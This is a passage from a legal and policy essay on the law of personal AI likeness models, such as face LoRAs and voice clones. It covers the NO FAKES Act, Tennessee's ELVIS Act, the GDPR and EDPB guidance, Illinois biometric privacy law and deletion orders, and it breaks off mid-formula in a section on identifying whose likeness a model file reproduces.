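The older law can still be used against some companies that sell voice clones. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued Lovo, a company that sells synthetic speech. They alleged that people working for Lovo had hired them through the freelance website Fiverr, telling Lehrman that the recordings were for academic research and Sage that they were test scripts for radio advertisements. Lovo then offered clones of both voices under invented names. A federal judge in New York dismissed the actors' trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, partly because copyright in a recording does not stop anyone from imitating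 the voice in it. But the judge let their claims under New York's likeness statute go ahead, reasoning that a digital clone of a voice can count as the person's voice.

That ruling decided only that the actors had a case if their allegations were true, but it suggests that a company selling access to a voice clone is already using the voice for trade, so the speaker can sue without a special rule about tools. A hobbyist who uploads a free model of an actress is harder to sue under a statute like New York's because they are not obviously trading in anything, and someone who keeps a model at home is not trading at all.

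The Bombay High Court has gone further, without any statute on voice clones. In 2024 it granted the singer Arijit Singh an interim order against several businesses, including providers of tools that convert other voices into his. The singer Asha Bhosle obtained a similar order in 2025. In both cases the court took the view that making such a tool available without permission violates a celebrity's personality rights, which are roughly the Indian equivalent of the right of publicity. These orders support treating the supply of the tool as a wrong in itself. But the judges made them before any trial, and their reasoning was about celebrities, so an accountant whose colleague had cloned her voice could not be confident of the same result.

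### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act, passed in 2024, lets a person sue anyone who distributes or makes available "an algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device" whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization.

This wording fits a LoRA well. The rule also doesn't require a sexual or fraudulent purpose, so a fan who trains a face model of a singer to make birthday cards and uploads it without asking her risks liability in Tennessee, but not under section 99 of the British Act. Stable Diffusion and Flux should be safe, since producing unauthorized likenesses is not plausibly their primary purpose.

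A separate part of Tennessee's law may matter more for private files. If a court finds that someone has violated a person's rights, it can order the destruction of the moulds, masters and other articles used to reproduce the offending item. A face model used to make an unlawful advertisement would seem to be such an article. The person depicted could therefore have an unpublished model destroyed, but only after its owner had used her likeness unlawfully in some other way.

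### The three tests in the NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would create a national right in a person's voice and visual likeness. According to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, an analysis by the American law firm Manatt, the bill introduced in May 2026 was the fourth version in roughly three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee then replaced the bill's text. The amended version, in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), treats copies and tools separately.

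A digital replica, under the bill, has to be highly realistic, readily identifiable as a particular person, and embodied in an image, a recording or a transmission. A LoRA is none of those things. It can only fall under the rule about tools, which applies to a "product or service" that meets any one of these tests:

1. It is "primarily designed" to produce digital replicas of "a specifically identified individual" without authorization.
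2. It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" other than producing such replicas.
3. Its supplier, or someone acting together with the supplier, promotes it as designed to produce them.

A face model of an actress that a stranger trained on film stills would probably meet the first test. The second could matter when a model is made with permission and then leaked, such as a voice clone that a speech clinic makes for a patient and a thief posts online. The clinic didn't design the clone for unauthorized use, but the clone has hardly any commercial use apart from imitating the patient, so the thief would probably still be liable. The third test could apply to a general voice-cloning app advertised as a way to make songs in a named singer's voice.

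Without advertising of that kind, a general app would usually fall outside the rule, because it is not designed around a particular person. The same is true of most nudification tools, the main target of section 99, although anyone who posted the resulting pictures could be liable.

The bill does not define "specifically identified". The better reading is that the product must be designed around a particular real person, whatever name it is given. If the phrase meant publicly named, a supplier could avoid the rule by calling the file "Test model", and Lovo's invented names for its voices would have helped Lovo. The bill does not define "product or service" either. A court would probably accept that a free download can be a product, since the bill provides for individual defendants, but "commercially significant" fits awkwardly with files that hobbyists give away.

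The three tests closely follow the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, the law against breaking copy protection that survived a free-speech challenge in *Corley*, the DVD case. That similarity should help the NO FAKES Act in court, but the bill omits two parts of the 1998 law. It does not ban making a tool, whereas the 1998 law bans manufacturing a forbidden device as well as supplying one. It also leaves out the phrase "component, or part thereof", which would have countered the argument that a LoRA is not a product for making replicas because it needs a base model.

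### What suppliers and hosts have to know

An individual who distributes a personal model is liable only if they know, or deliberately avoid learning, that it is an unauthorized tool of this kind. Someone who trained the model can rarely deny knowing this. Someone who reposts thousands of vaguely named files might be able to, unless they guessed what the files were and chose not to check.

Hosting platforms get more protection. A site that mainly provides access to users' uploads is liable only after it has received a valid notice or a court order, or has deliberately avoided receiving one. The notice has to identify the person depicted and the file, and include a signed statement that the sender believes in good faith that the file is unlawful. If a moderator at Hugging Face found a face model of an actress and left it up, the company would therefore not be liable until she sent a valid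 notice.

Hugging Face may not be this sort of site. The bill defines user uploads as "a video, image, audio file, or other similar material", and a file of matrices is not very similar to a video. If a court decided that model files did not count as user uploads, a site devoted to them could qualify for the notice system only by registering an agent with the US Copyright Office.

A host that receives a valid notice keeps its protection from liability if it removes the item as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. But several other rules cover only fake pictures and recordings, not tools.

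| | Fake picture or recording | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| Host must remove the item named in the notice | Yes | Yes |
| Host must block matching copies uploaded later | Yes, on sites for user uploads and some music services | No |
| Penalty for falsely claiming that the item is an unlawful replica or tool | At least $25,000 | Not clearly covered |
| Lower damages for a host that reasonably believed the item was not a replica | Yes | No |

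The lack of a duty to block later copies is a serious weakness. If ten users re-upload a LoRA after its removal, the woman it depicts has to find all ten copies and include each in a notice. A host could easily recognize exact copies of a model file by computing a digital fingerprint, as the bill requires for pictures. Changing a few numbers in the file could defeat the simplest kind of fingerprint, but so can altering a picture, and the bill lets hosts choose more robust methods.

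An uploader who thinks a removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, signed in person before a notary. The uploader must also assert that the item is not a digital replica, is an authorized use of one, or falls under an exception. These options do not work for tools. No model is a digital replica, so anyone who uploads a face model can truthfully assert that it "is not a digital replica", whether or not the model is lawful. The host may choose to restore the file after 14 days unless the person depicted has sued.

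### Sites that specialize in personal models

The bill withholds its protections for online services from any site whose "primary function" is to distribute unlawful tools of this kind. Hugging Face and Civitai probably would not fit that description. Even before Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, such models were a minority of what it hosted. A smaller site set up to collect the models Civitai removed might well fit it.

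Without these protections, a site that mainly distributes unlawful tools could be liable as soon as it knew that a file was unlawful, even if nobody had complained. But a different clause protects any person or company that is "not an online service" if they remove the material as soon as feasible after learning of the violation. The definition of an online service excludes such a site, so read literally, this clause gives it back some protection.

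The damages are stranger still, because an online service that has not made a good-faith effort to comply would owe $750,000 for each unlawful tool, while a company that is not an online service would owe $25,000. A site devoted to personal models would therefore face a far lower fixed sum per model than a general platform that ignored its duties. The site could owe more, because the person depicted can claim her actual losses and the site's profits if these exceed the fixed sum, and a court can add punitive damages for wilful conduct. Even so, the drafters are unlikely to have intended this difference.

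### What an uploader would pay

An individual would owe $5,000 per tool, or the actual losses and profits if these were higher. The fixed amount would not depend on how many people downloaded the file. One Civitai account had uploaded 975 models tagged "Celebrity". If each were an unlawful tool depicting a different person, and all of those people sued, the fixed damages would total $4,875,000. The bill would not apply to anything the uploader did before it became law.

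Five thousand dollars is not much for the person depicted, given what a lawsuit costs, but a plaintiff who wins also recovers reasonable legal fees. If she presents a valid notice and a sworn statement of her purpose, a court clerk must also order the host to disclose whatever information it has that identifies an anonymous uploader. This would be more useful to an ordinary woman than the damages, because she might learn that the uploader was someone she knew. No judge has to find merit in her claim first, so people who upload lawful satire under a pseudonym could also lose their anonymity.

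Developers of base models would be well protected, because the supplier of a general product would not be liable for replicas that other people make with it unless the product meets one of the three tests. Black Forest Labs, for example, would not be liable for a fake video that somebody made by combining Flux with a face model.

### The effect on state laws

The bill would override state-law claims that protect a person's voice and likeness against digital replicas "in an expressive work", such as a film or a song. It would preserve claims under state law that existed on 2 January 2025, including claims about supplying products that can make replicas. The ELVIS Act would therefore survive. Newer state laws specifically about sexual or election-related replicas would also survive.

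A state that passed its own version of the ELVIS Act in 2027 would be in a less certain position. Its supporters could argue that a model file is not an expressive work and that Congress had left the matter to the states. Opponents would answer that Congress had no reason to preserve the older laws on tools unless it meant to override newer ones.

The bill overrides any "cause of action", which normally means a ground on which one person can sue another, so it probably would not stop a state from prosecuting people for possessing a personal model. The First Amendment would still be the main obstacle to such an offence.

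### Making, keeping and using a model in private

The bill creates liability only for forms of supply. For replicas, these are publicly displaying or distributing a replica, or otherwise making it available to the public. For tools, they are "distributing, importing, transmitting, or otherwise making available to the public". The committee's amendments moved the bill slightly further from covering private conduct. The original gave people control over the use of their likeness in a replica, which could arguably include making one, and the amended version gives them control over "the use of a digital replica".

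A man could train a face model of his neighbour, keep it on his laptop and make pictures that he shows to nobody without violating any of this, even if the pictures were sexual. Downloading and keeping a model that somebody else made would not violate the bill either. It is less clear whether he would violate it by emailing the model to one friend. He would have transmitted it, but the words "otherwise making available to the public" suggest that all the listed acts have to involve the public.

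If he did post a picture of her, she could sue him and ask for an injunction. A judge might order him to delete the model as well, since the bill allows "injunctive or other equitable relief". But unlike Tennessee's law, the bill does not expressly mention destroying the things used to make the copies, so she could not count on such an order.

European proposals for a likeness right have had a similar limit. The Danish government's 2025 plan to amend copyright law would give everyone a right against realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice. The right concerns sharing the imitations with the public, so it would not cover someone who made a model and shared nothing.

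The bill addresses vague consent. During a person's lifetime, a licence would last at most ten years and would need a signed document with "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses". A licence for a child would need court approval and would end after five years or when the child turned eighteen, whichever came first. Contracts governed by a union agreement on digital replicas would be exempt. Greg Marston, a voice-over artist, unknowingly signed away unlimited AI use of his voice in 2005. Had these rules been in force then, he would have had a good argument that his permission was invalid, but they would not apply to contracts signed before the bill becomes law.

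When a licence expires, a studio could keep showing a film it had already made with an actor's replica, but it would have no right to release new performances. The bill would not require the studio to delete the actor's face model, so the actor would have to get that requirement written into the contract.

### Progress in the Senate

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026 by voice vote, which does not record how each member voted. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that four senators, including Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, raised concerns, mostly about free speech. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, describes the approval as unanimous, which makes the support sound firmer than it was.

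On 30 September, Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a formal vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected. He questioned whether the bill might apply to the AI-made pictures that President Trump posts or to the satirical website The Onion, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico. He also told Blackburn he was willing to work with her on it.

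Such an objection blocks only the fast route, and the Senate could still debate and vote on the bill in the ordinary way. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Free-speech objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Writing for the group, Mullin (2026) argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. Trendacosta (2026), also writing for the EFF, objects in *Tell Congress* that it would add another layer of internet censorship when it should address the privacy harms that replicas cause.

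The sponsors have a reasonable answer to the fear that satire would become unlawful, because the bill exempts replicas used in genuine news, commentary, satire or parody, and in documentaries that do not falsely appear authentic, unless the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. The Onion would probably win if it were sued over a realistic fake video. An obvious cartoon of a politician would not be a digital replica, because it is not highly realistic. Chris Coons, the Delaware Democrat who introduced the bill, called it a "real compromise", and Blackburn told the Senate that it was aimed at scams that would plainly be illegal offline.

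But platforms may still remove exempt material before any court considers the exemption. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the bill gives platforms a financial incentive to remove too much. The bill's text supports that claim, since a platform that wrongly removes a parody owes its maker nothing, while one that wrongly leaves up an unlawful replica could owe $25,000 even if it tried to comply. Many people who post jokes will not visit a notary to have one restored. The penalty for false notices should discourage some abuse, particularly since a person who fails to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as having lied.

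TikTok and YouTube disagree with NetChoice and support the bill. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, also supports it, and its open letter in favour had more than 16,000 signatures.

Video games raise a narrower problem. American courts have allowed musicians and college athletes to sue over realistic versions of themselves in games, and many games let players design characters who could resemble real people. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, said the bill's duties for game developers and some other businesses still needed attention. The committee had already made some changes that should help developers. Under the amended bill, characters and other material that players create inside a game no longer count as user uploads, so they would not make the game subject to the takedown system. The bill also excuses a purely coincidental resemblance to someone who is not publicly known or whose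 likeness has no commercial value.

Trendacosta's point about privacy deserves more attention than the sponsors have given it. A transferable licence and a right that can last for 70 years after death are useful to a singer or an actor's heirs, but the neighbour does not want to license her face. She wants to stop the man next door from having a model of it, and a right to control public uses does not let her do that.

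The bill's rule on tools creates its own free-speech problems, although most of this argument has been about finished pictures and recordings. Every exception for satire and news depends on how someone uses a digital replica. A person who shares a voice clone of a prime minister for other people's comedy sketches may not have made a replica yet, so it is unclear how the exception would apply. The bill's protections against false claims and honest mistakes are also weaker for tools than for pictures, so platforms would have even more reason to remove a disputed model than a disputed video. A comedian could publish the sketch and keep the clone, but would take a legal risk by posting the clone for other comedians to use.

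## Treating the model file as personal or biometric data

If a model file is data about the person it depicts, privacy law may already restrict who can keep it, and regulating possession may not require a new offence. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to anyone who processes personal data, which includes storing it. In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act imposes duties on private entities that possess a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face. Neither law requires a sexual purpose or an intent to defraud, so both could in principle apply to a model that has never produced anything.

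### The European regulators' opinion

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The Irish data protection regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, whether an AI model trained on personal data always falls outside that definition. The EDPB answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) and said regulators should judge most models case by case. A developer who claims a model is anonymous has to show that people are very unlikely to extract personal data about anyone in the training set, either from the weights or by querying the model.

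The EDPB was much firmer about models designed to reproduce the people they were trained on. It said these "cannot be considered anonymous", and its first example is a voice clone, a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their voice. The Board did not mention face models, but there seems to be no reason to treat a LoRA fine-tuned on photographs of a neighbour differently. The Board accepts that information can relate to a person even if only software can reveal the link, so the file can still be personal data even though nobody can see her face by opening it.

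The opinion is guidance, and courts could disagree with it. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* counted 161 uses of "may" or "might" in the opinion and predicted that national regulators would diverge. The voice example is one of the few points where the Board took a definite position.

The EDPB has since proposed a test that suits personal models well, in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A regulator would compare what someone can infer about a person from the model with what they could infer from a version made without that person's data. If a significant inference is possible only from the original model, that model relates to the person. The LoRA of the neighbour was trained only on photographs of her, so without them there would be no LoRA, and Flux alone would draw a stranger. The comparison is less clear for a film star whom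 the base model can already draw.

### The argument that weights contain no personal data

The main statement of the opposite view is *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper that Hamburg's data protection authority published five months before the Board's opinion. A language model breaks text into fragments called tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model then learns which tokens tend to follow which. The authority argues that these patterns are information about language, with no targeted link to any particular Mia Müller.

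Researchers have made language models repeat parts of their training data, including personal details. Hamburg replies that these attacks take expertise and money, and that checking the results requires access to the original training data. It doubts that people are reasonably likely to use such attacks, which is the legal test. On this view, storing a language model is not processing personal data, and nobody can demand that a company erase the model itself. The Danish regulator had already compared an AI model to a statistical report, which does not become personal data just because it was made using personal data.

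This is a serious argument about large language models, but little of it applies to a face model, which is made to provide a targeted link to one person. Unlike a statistical report, which combines information about many people, a LoRA trained on twenty photographs of one woman combines information only about her. A user can produce her likeness by typing the trigger word, without attacking the model, and her friends can recognize her without seeing the training photographs. Hamburg's data protection authority limited its paper to language models, so it might well agree.

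The law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data*. It argues that identifying someone from a model requires the right prompt, so whether the model contains personal data depends on whether users of a particular application are likely to enter that prompt. Users of a face model almost certainly will enter it.

### Holders who do not know whom a file depicts

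The EDPB accepts that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, so someone who downloaded a face model called "Test model" might argue that it is anonymous for them. Under the draft guidelines, however, the model is personal data for the holder if they could identify the woman it depicts by means they are reasonably likely to use, and the Board warns against relying on a holder's lack of motivation to identify her. Anyone who runs the file can generate as many pictures of her face as they like and put them into a face-search website.

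A hosting platform would find it even harder to call such a file anonymous. If a holder is likely to pass data to someone who can identify the person, the Board treats the data as personal for the holder too. Anyone can download the file from a public page, including the woman's colleagues, who could identify her.

These guidelines are not final. The consultation on them ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data, but the member states' negotiating position keeps the current one. The member states still have to reach a deal with the European Parliament.

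### Duties of companies and hosts

A company needs a legal basis to keep a face model or voice clone. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) lists consent, contract and legitimate interest as examples. A company without the person's permission would usually rely on legitimate interest. It would have to name a real and lawful interest and show that it needs the data to pursue that interest and that the person's own interests do not outweigh it.

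The EDPB puts a lot of weight on what people could reasonably expect. A woman who posts holiday photographs does not expect a company she has never dealt with to sell a model of her face. The makers of a comedy programme that uses a clone of the prime minister's voice have a better case, and the GDPR requires member states to protect journalism and artistic expression.

The legal basis also affects what happens when permission ends. If a studio relies on an actor's consent, she can withdraw it and ask the studio to erase her face model. If the studio relies on a contract, it can keep the model for as long as it needs it to perform the contract. Either way, she is better off than under the NO FAKES Act, which would not require the studio to delete the model.

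The right to erasure is difficult to apply to AI. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes that a large model need not hold a person's data as a separate record that someone could find and remove. With a LoRA, however, the company can delete the file. The Board says regulators may order the erasure of a whole model if this is proportionate, given the cost and alternatives such as retraining. These factors would often justify keeping a base model with millions of users, but they give little reason to keep a face model, because retraining it without the woman's photographs would leave nothing useful.

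A company that acquires a model is expected to check whether the model's developer broke the law, and to check more carefully if the risks are greater. A LoRA named after an actress and uploaded by a stranger with no mention of consent should fail even a quick check.

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that if a model is personal data, then uploading it to Hugging Face, storing it there or downloading it is processing. The uploader is plainly responsible, but a host's responsibility is harder to determine because the host might say that it only stores other people's files.

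The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar defence in *Russmedia* (2025). Somebody had posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The court held that the marketplace shared responsibility for the data, should have checked advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and could not rely on the usual legal protection for hosts.

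A platform for AI models might have similar duties, but the ruling depended partly on the information being sensitive, and an ordinary face model may not count as sensitive data. The GDPR gives biometric data extra protection only when someone processes it to uniquely identify a person, and the user of a face model generally already knows whose face it is. The Board's opinion did not cover sensitive data.

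### Private possession and the household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, people would need a legal basis for their address books and family albums. But the exemption may also protect a man who trains a face model of his neighbour and keeps it on his laptop.

The Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who posted details about her colleagues on a public website. In *Ryneš* (2014), it did not cover a Czech homeowner's security camera that also filmed the street and the house opposite. Uploading a face model to a public site would therefore fall outside the exemption, and so would making one for a paid bounty, which is commercial.

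If the man filmed his neighbour in the street for training pictures, she might be able to rely on *Ryneš*. If he copied them from her Instagram page and showed the results to nobody, he has a good argument that the activity was private. She could reply that modelling someone outside his household against her wishes is not purely his own affair, but he would probably win, because a private address book also contains people from outside the household. The outcome is less clear if he sent the file to one friend.

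The exemption does not cover companies that provide the means for private processing. The neighbour might therefore be able to make an online voice-cloning service delete a clone of her, even if she could not use the GDPR to make the man delete one from his own disk. She would first have to find out that the service held the clone. She could ask the company whether it held data about her, but a customer may have stored the clone under an invented name, and the company might need a recording of her voice to find it.

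### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* lists the "biometric identifiers" it covers as voiceprints, fingerprints, retina or iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. A private entity needs a written release from the person before collecting one. An entity that possesses one must publish a policy for destroying it and store it with reasonable care, and may not sell it or otherwise profit from it. The person can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proving further harm.

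The Act's definition of "private entity" includes individuals, and the Act has no household exemption. A man in Chicago with his neighbour's voiceprint on his laptop could therefore owe her the same duties as Google would. The Act comes closer than the GDPR to regulating private possession, but it covers how people obtain and keep biometric identifiers and does not ban having them. It protects the neighbour only if the man's file is a biometric identifier.

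A stored voice profile is the best candidate for biometric data, because engineers also use lists of numbers like Typecast's speaker embeddings to recognize speakers. Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed against ElevenLabs for plaintiffs including an audiobook narrator, defines a voiceprint as a "mathematical signature" of a voice's unique acoustic features. That definition would fit an embedding very well, but it is the plaintiffs' own, and no court has adopted it yet.

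*Delgado v. Meta* suggests that a company may not have a sufficient defense if it says it uses the numbers only to generate speech and never to identify anyone. An Illinois woman accuses Meta of collecting voiceprints, and in 2026 a federal judge in California refused to rule for Meta before trial. According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, the parties still dispute whether Meta obtained her recordings in a way capable of identifying her. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg concludes that companies risk being sued if their voice data could identify people, even if they never use it to do so.

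A fine-tuned voice model is a harder case because it may not contain a list of numbers that anyone can compare with another recording. A face LoRA is harder still, because training one does not involve measuring a face in any ordinary sense, and the Act excludes photographs. Courts have allowed claims over face scans that companies made from photographs, but those companies made the scans to recognize people. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that numerical "face signatures" that could not identify anyone were outside the Act.

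The owner of the LoRA probably has a better argument than the neighbour. She could say that the LoRA identifies her, since anyone who runs it sees her face, but a photograph identifies her in the same way, and photographs are excluded. If the owner used face-mapping software to sort or crop the training pictures, however, that step might itself have been a scan of her face.

### The 2026 voice lawsuits

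In May 2026 a group of Chicago journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed nine class actions against Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and other companies, according to Capitol News Illinois. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) says the complaint against Nvidia accuses it of taking voiceprints from public recordings and commercially distributing the resulting models. Baird Holm's *Evolving AI Claims* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs suing Google have added right-of-publicity claims.

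These complaints mainly concern training general speech products on many people's voices. If a court held that a general speech model contained the voiceprints of the people it was trained on, it would be hard to deny that a clone of one narrator's voice contained hers. A ruling for the companies would be less informative about such clones, because a model trained on thousands of speakers has a much weaker link to any one of them.

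Permission can also defeat voiceprint claims. In September 2026, a judge dismissed a separate lawsuit against Meta under California law because the plaintiff had authorized the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). Vague permission should be harder to rely on in Illinois, which requires a written release.

### Orders to delete models

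The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces these orders to the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected data from Facebook users. The FTC ordered the consultancy to delete any algorithms derived even partly from that data.

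The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, is a closer precedent for personal models. Everalbum had to delete the photographs of users who had closed their accounts, and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. It also had to delete the "face embeddings" of users who had not expressly consented, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Sharpens Focus on Biometrics with Facial Recognition Settlement*. Each embedding describes one person's face in numbers, much as a voice profile describes one person's voice. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said the order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception", in a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum.

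The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" from the data. An order about a face model should use similar wording. It would then cover a file that merged the LoRA with a base model, and probably a new LoRA trained on pictures the old one generated.

The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it is no help against a hobbyist. It may also be moving away from deletion orders. In 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view them as "the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. He kept the option open but said that a remedy has to solve the problem. Deleting a face model of someone who never agreed to it destroys very little besides the unlawful data, whereas deleting a commercial recognition system may also destroy years of legitimate work.

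### What compliance can prove

A company can show a regulator its deletion logs, let inspectors search its servers and have an executive certify that the model is gone. This is reasonable evidence about the servers searched, but it cannot rule out copies elsewhere. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a supplier cannot withdraw a model's weights after sharing them, whereas the provider of an online service can cut off access. An order against Typecast could therefore stop a voice profile being used, but an order against a platform hosting a LoRA would only stop further downloads.

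An order can also cover the training photographs, as the order against Everalbum did, to make retraining harder. But it cannot remove every picture of the woman from the internet.

Compliance is harder to verify if a company claims to have removed one person from a larger model that it wants to keep. An inspector could prompt the model for that person's likeness and get a stranger, but this might mean only that the prompts were wrong. Brännvall and colleagues describe a similar problem with tests for whether a model reveals whose data it was trained on. If a test wrongly flags about one record in 1,000, a few real leaks in a set of that size would not stand out. They want testers to validate their methods on cases with known answers. For a likeness, the inspector could first check that the same prompts worked on a copy of the model from before the removal.

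None of this helps much with a private individual. A man under a court order can hand over his laptop and keep a copy of the model on a memory stick. If the police later find the copy, they can prove that he disobeyed, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that he complied.

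## Deciding whether a given file is a model of a particular person

If the police search a man's laptop for a model of his neighbour, somebody has to recognize the model among his files. Whether they can depends partly on how the law describes such a model and partly on what an investigator can learn from the file.

### Three wordings and five hard cases

Suppose three countries ban models of an identified person made without that person's consent, and their laws differ only in how they describe the file. The first law covers files "primarily designed" to produce the person's likeness, the wording of the NO FAKES Act. The second covers files "made or adapted for use" in producing it, a phrase from section 72 of the British Act. The third covers files "marketed as" a way to produce it, which is close to another test in the NO FAKES Act.

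A LoRA with an actress's name in the title and a row of sample pictures of her falls under all three laws. These cases are harder:

- A merged model. Someone adds face LoRAs of forty actresses to Flux and saves the result as one large file, which can still draw everything else that Flux can.
- An actor in a film role. A LoRA trained on stills from a detective film draws the detective, and the uploader names it after the character.
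- An unlabelled look-alike. A file called "Test model" draws a woman who looks very like a famous singer. Its maker says he trained it on someone else, who agreed.
- A stored voice profile. A customer of an online speech service has cloned a colleague's voice and told nobody.
- A folder of training photos. A man has cropped thirty pictures of his neighbour to the same size and captioned each with a trigger word, but has not trained anything yet.

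The answers below are readings of the words, and a court might disagree with some of them.

| File | "Primarily designed" | "Made or adapted for use" | "Marketed as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged model | Doubtful | Yes | Only if the uploader advertises the actresses |
| Actor in a film role | Probably | Probably | Only if the advertising names the actor or shows his face |
| Unlabelled look-alike | Only if the maker meant to imitate the singer | Only if the maker meant to imitate the singer | No |
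| Stored voice profile | Yes | Yes | No |
| Folder of training photos | No | Possibly | Only if he offers it as a way to model her |

The laws treat the merged model differently because "primarily" requires comparing one purpose with all the others. Drawing the forty faces is a small part of what the file can do, so its maker could argue that it is a general image model. "Adapted" requires no such comparison. It covers the file if he added the LoRAs so that people could draw the actresses, so he can't avoid the law just by merging a face model into a base model. It would not cover a hobbyist who blended in one actress's LoRA because he liked how it drew skin, although a jury might not believe that was his reason.

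A film LoRA that cannot draw the detective without drawing the actor should count as a model of the actor, even if the uploader says he wanted only the detective. A character in a full mask would be different, because the LoRA could draw the character without the actor's face. A US federal appeals court heard a similar argument in *Wendt v. Host* (1997), in which two actors from the television comedy *Cheers* sued over robots in airport bars that resembled their characters. The company had a licence from the studio, but the court let the case go ahead because the actors had not lost the rights in their own faces by playing the characters.

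Nobody can settle the look-alike case from the pictures alone. The maker made the file to produce the singer's likeness if he trained it on her, or on a double he chose for her resemblance to the singer, but not if the resemblance is accidental. Accidental resemblances will occur, even in files made without a photograph of anyone. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, trained a system on thousands of face LoRAs and used it to generate new LoRAs of people who do not exist. Someone who makes enough of these will eventually produce one that looks like a real person.

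The voice profile is a model of the colleague under either wording about purpose, provided the law covers data on a company's server. It isn't one under the "marketed as" wording, because nobody has marketed it, and people don't market files they keep to themselves. That wording is therefore a sensible test for a shop or a hosting platform but nearly useless for a possession offence.

"Made or adapted for use" goes too far when applied to the photo folder. The man adapted the pictures for training, so possessing the folder might well be a crime under a law that also covered anything that facilitates making a likeness, as the British sections do. A legislature could avoid this by requiring that the file itself produce the likeness once someone loads it into a compatible base model. The captioned photographs would still be good evidence of what he was planning. With that limit, "made or adapted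 for use" is probably the best of the three wordings for a possession offence.

### Names, tags and sample images

A moderator normally starts with the title, tags and description, and with any record of the training inside the file. These give the moderator only the name the uploader chose. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 63,288 image LoRAs from a large hosting platform and found that 21% came from a training program that records a lot of detail, including information about the pictures and how often each trigger word appeared. Another 45% came from a program that records little more than the base model, the amount of training and one trigger word. Uploaders can also edit or delete these records.

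Labels can sort many files when uploaders are honest. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 221,304 models on Civitai, 15.27% of which had a flag for targeting real people. That percentage doesn't measure how accurate the labels are, because it leaves out any unflagged files that also depicted someone real.

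Sample images are more informative if they show a face. The moderator gives a face-recognition program the samples and some photographs of the person, and the program returns a score for how similar the faces are. Someone has to choose the score that counts as a match. Accuracy figures for ordinary photographs may not hold for generated faces, which are often slightly wrong, and neither Africa and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues tested whether they do. The uploader also chooses the samples, and can post ones that show no face.

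### Running the model

A moderator who runs the model doesn't have to rely on the uploader's samples, but needs a prompt that makes the model depict its subject. Qiu and colleagues designed a method for finding such prompts for image LoRAs that have no reliable label. It takes the LoRA and a compatible base model and produces a prompt and a set of pictures.

It relies on a standard way of splitting up BA, the correction that a LoRA adds to a matrix in the base model:

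BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

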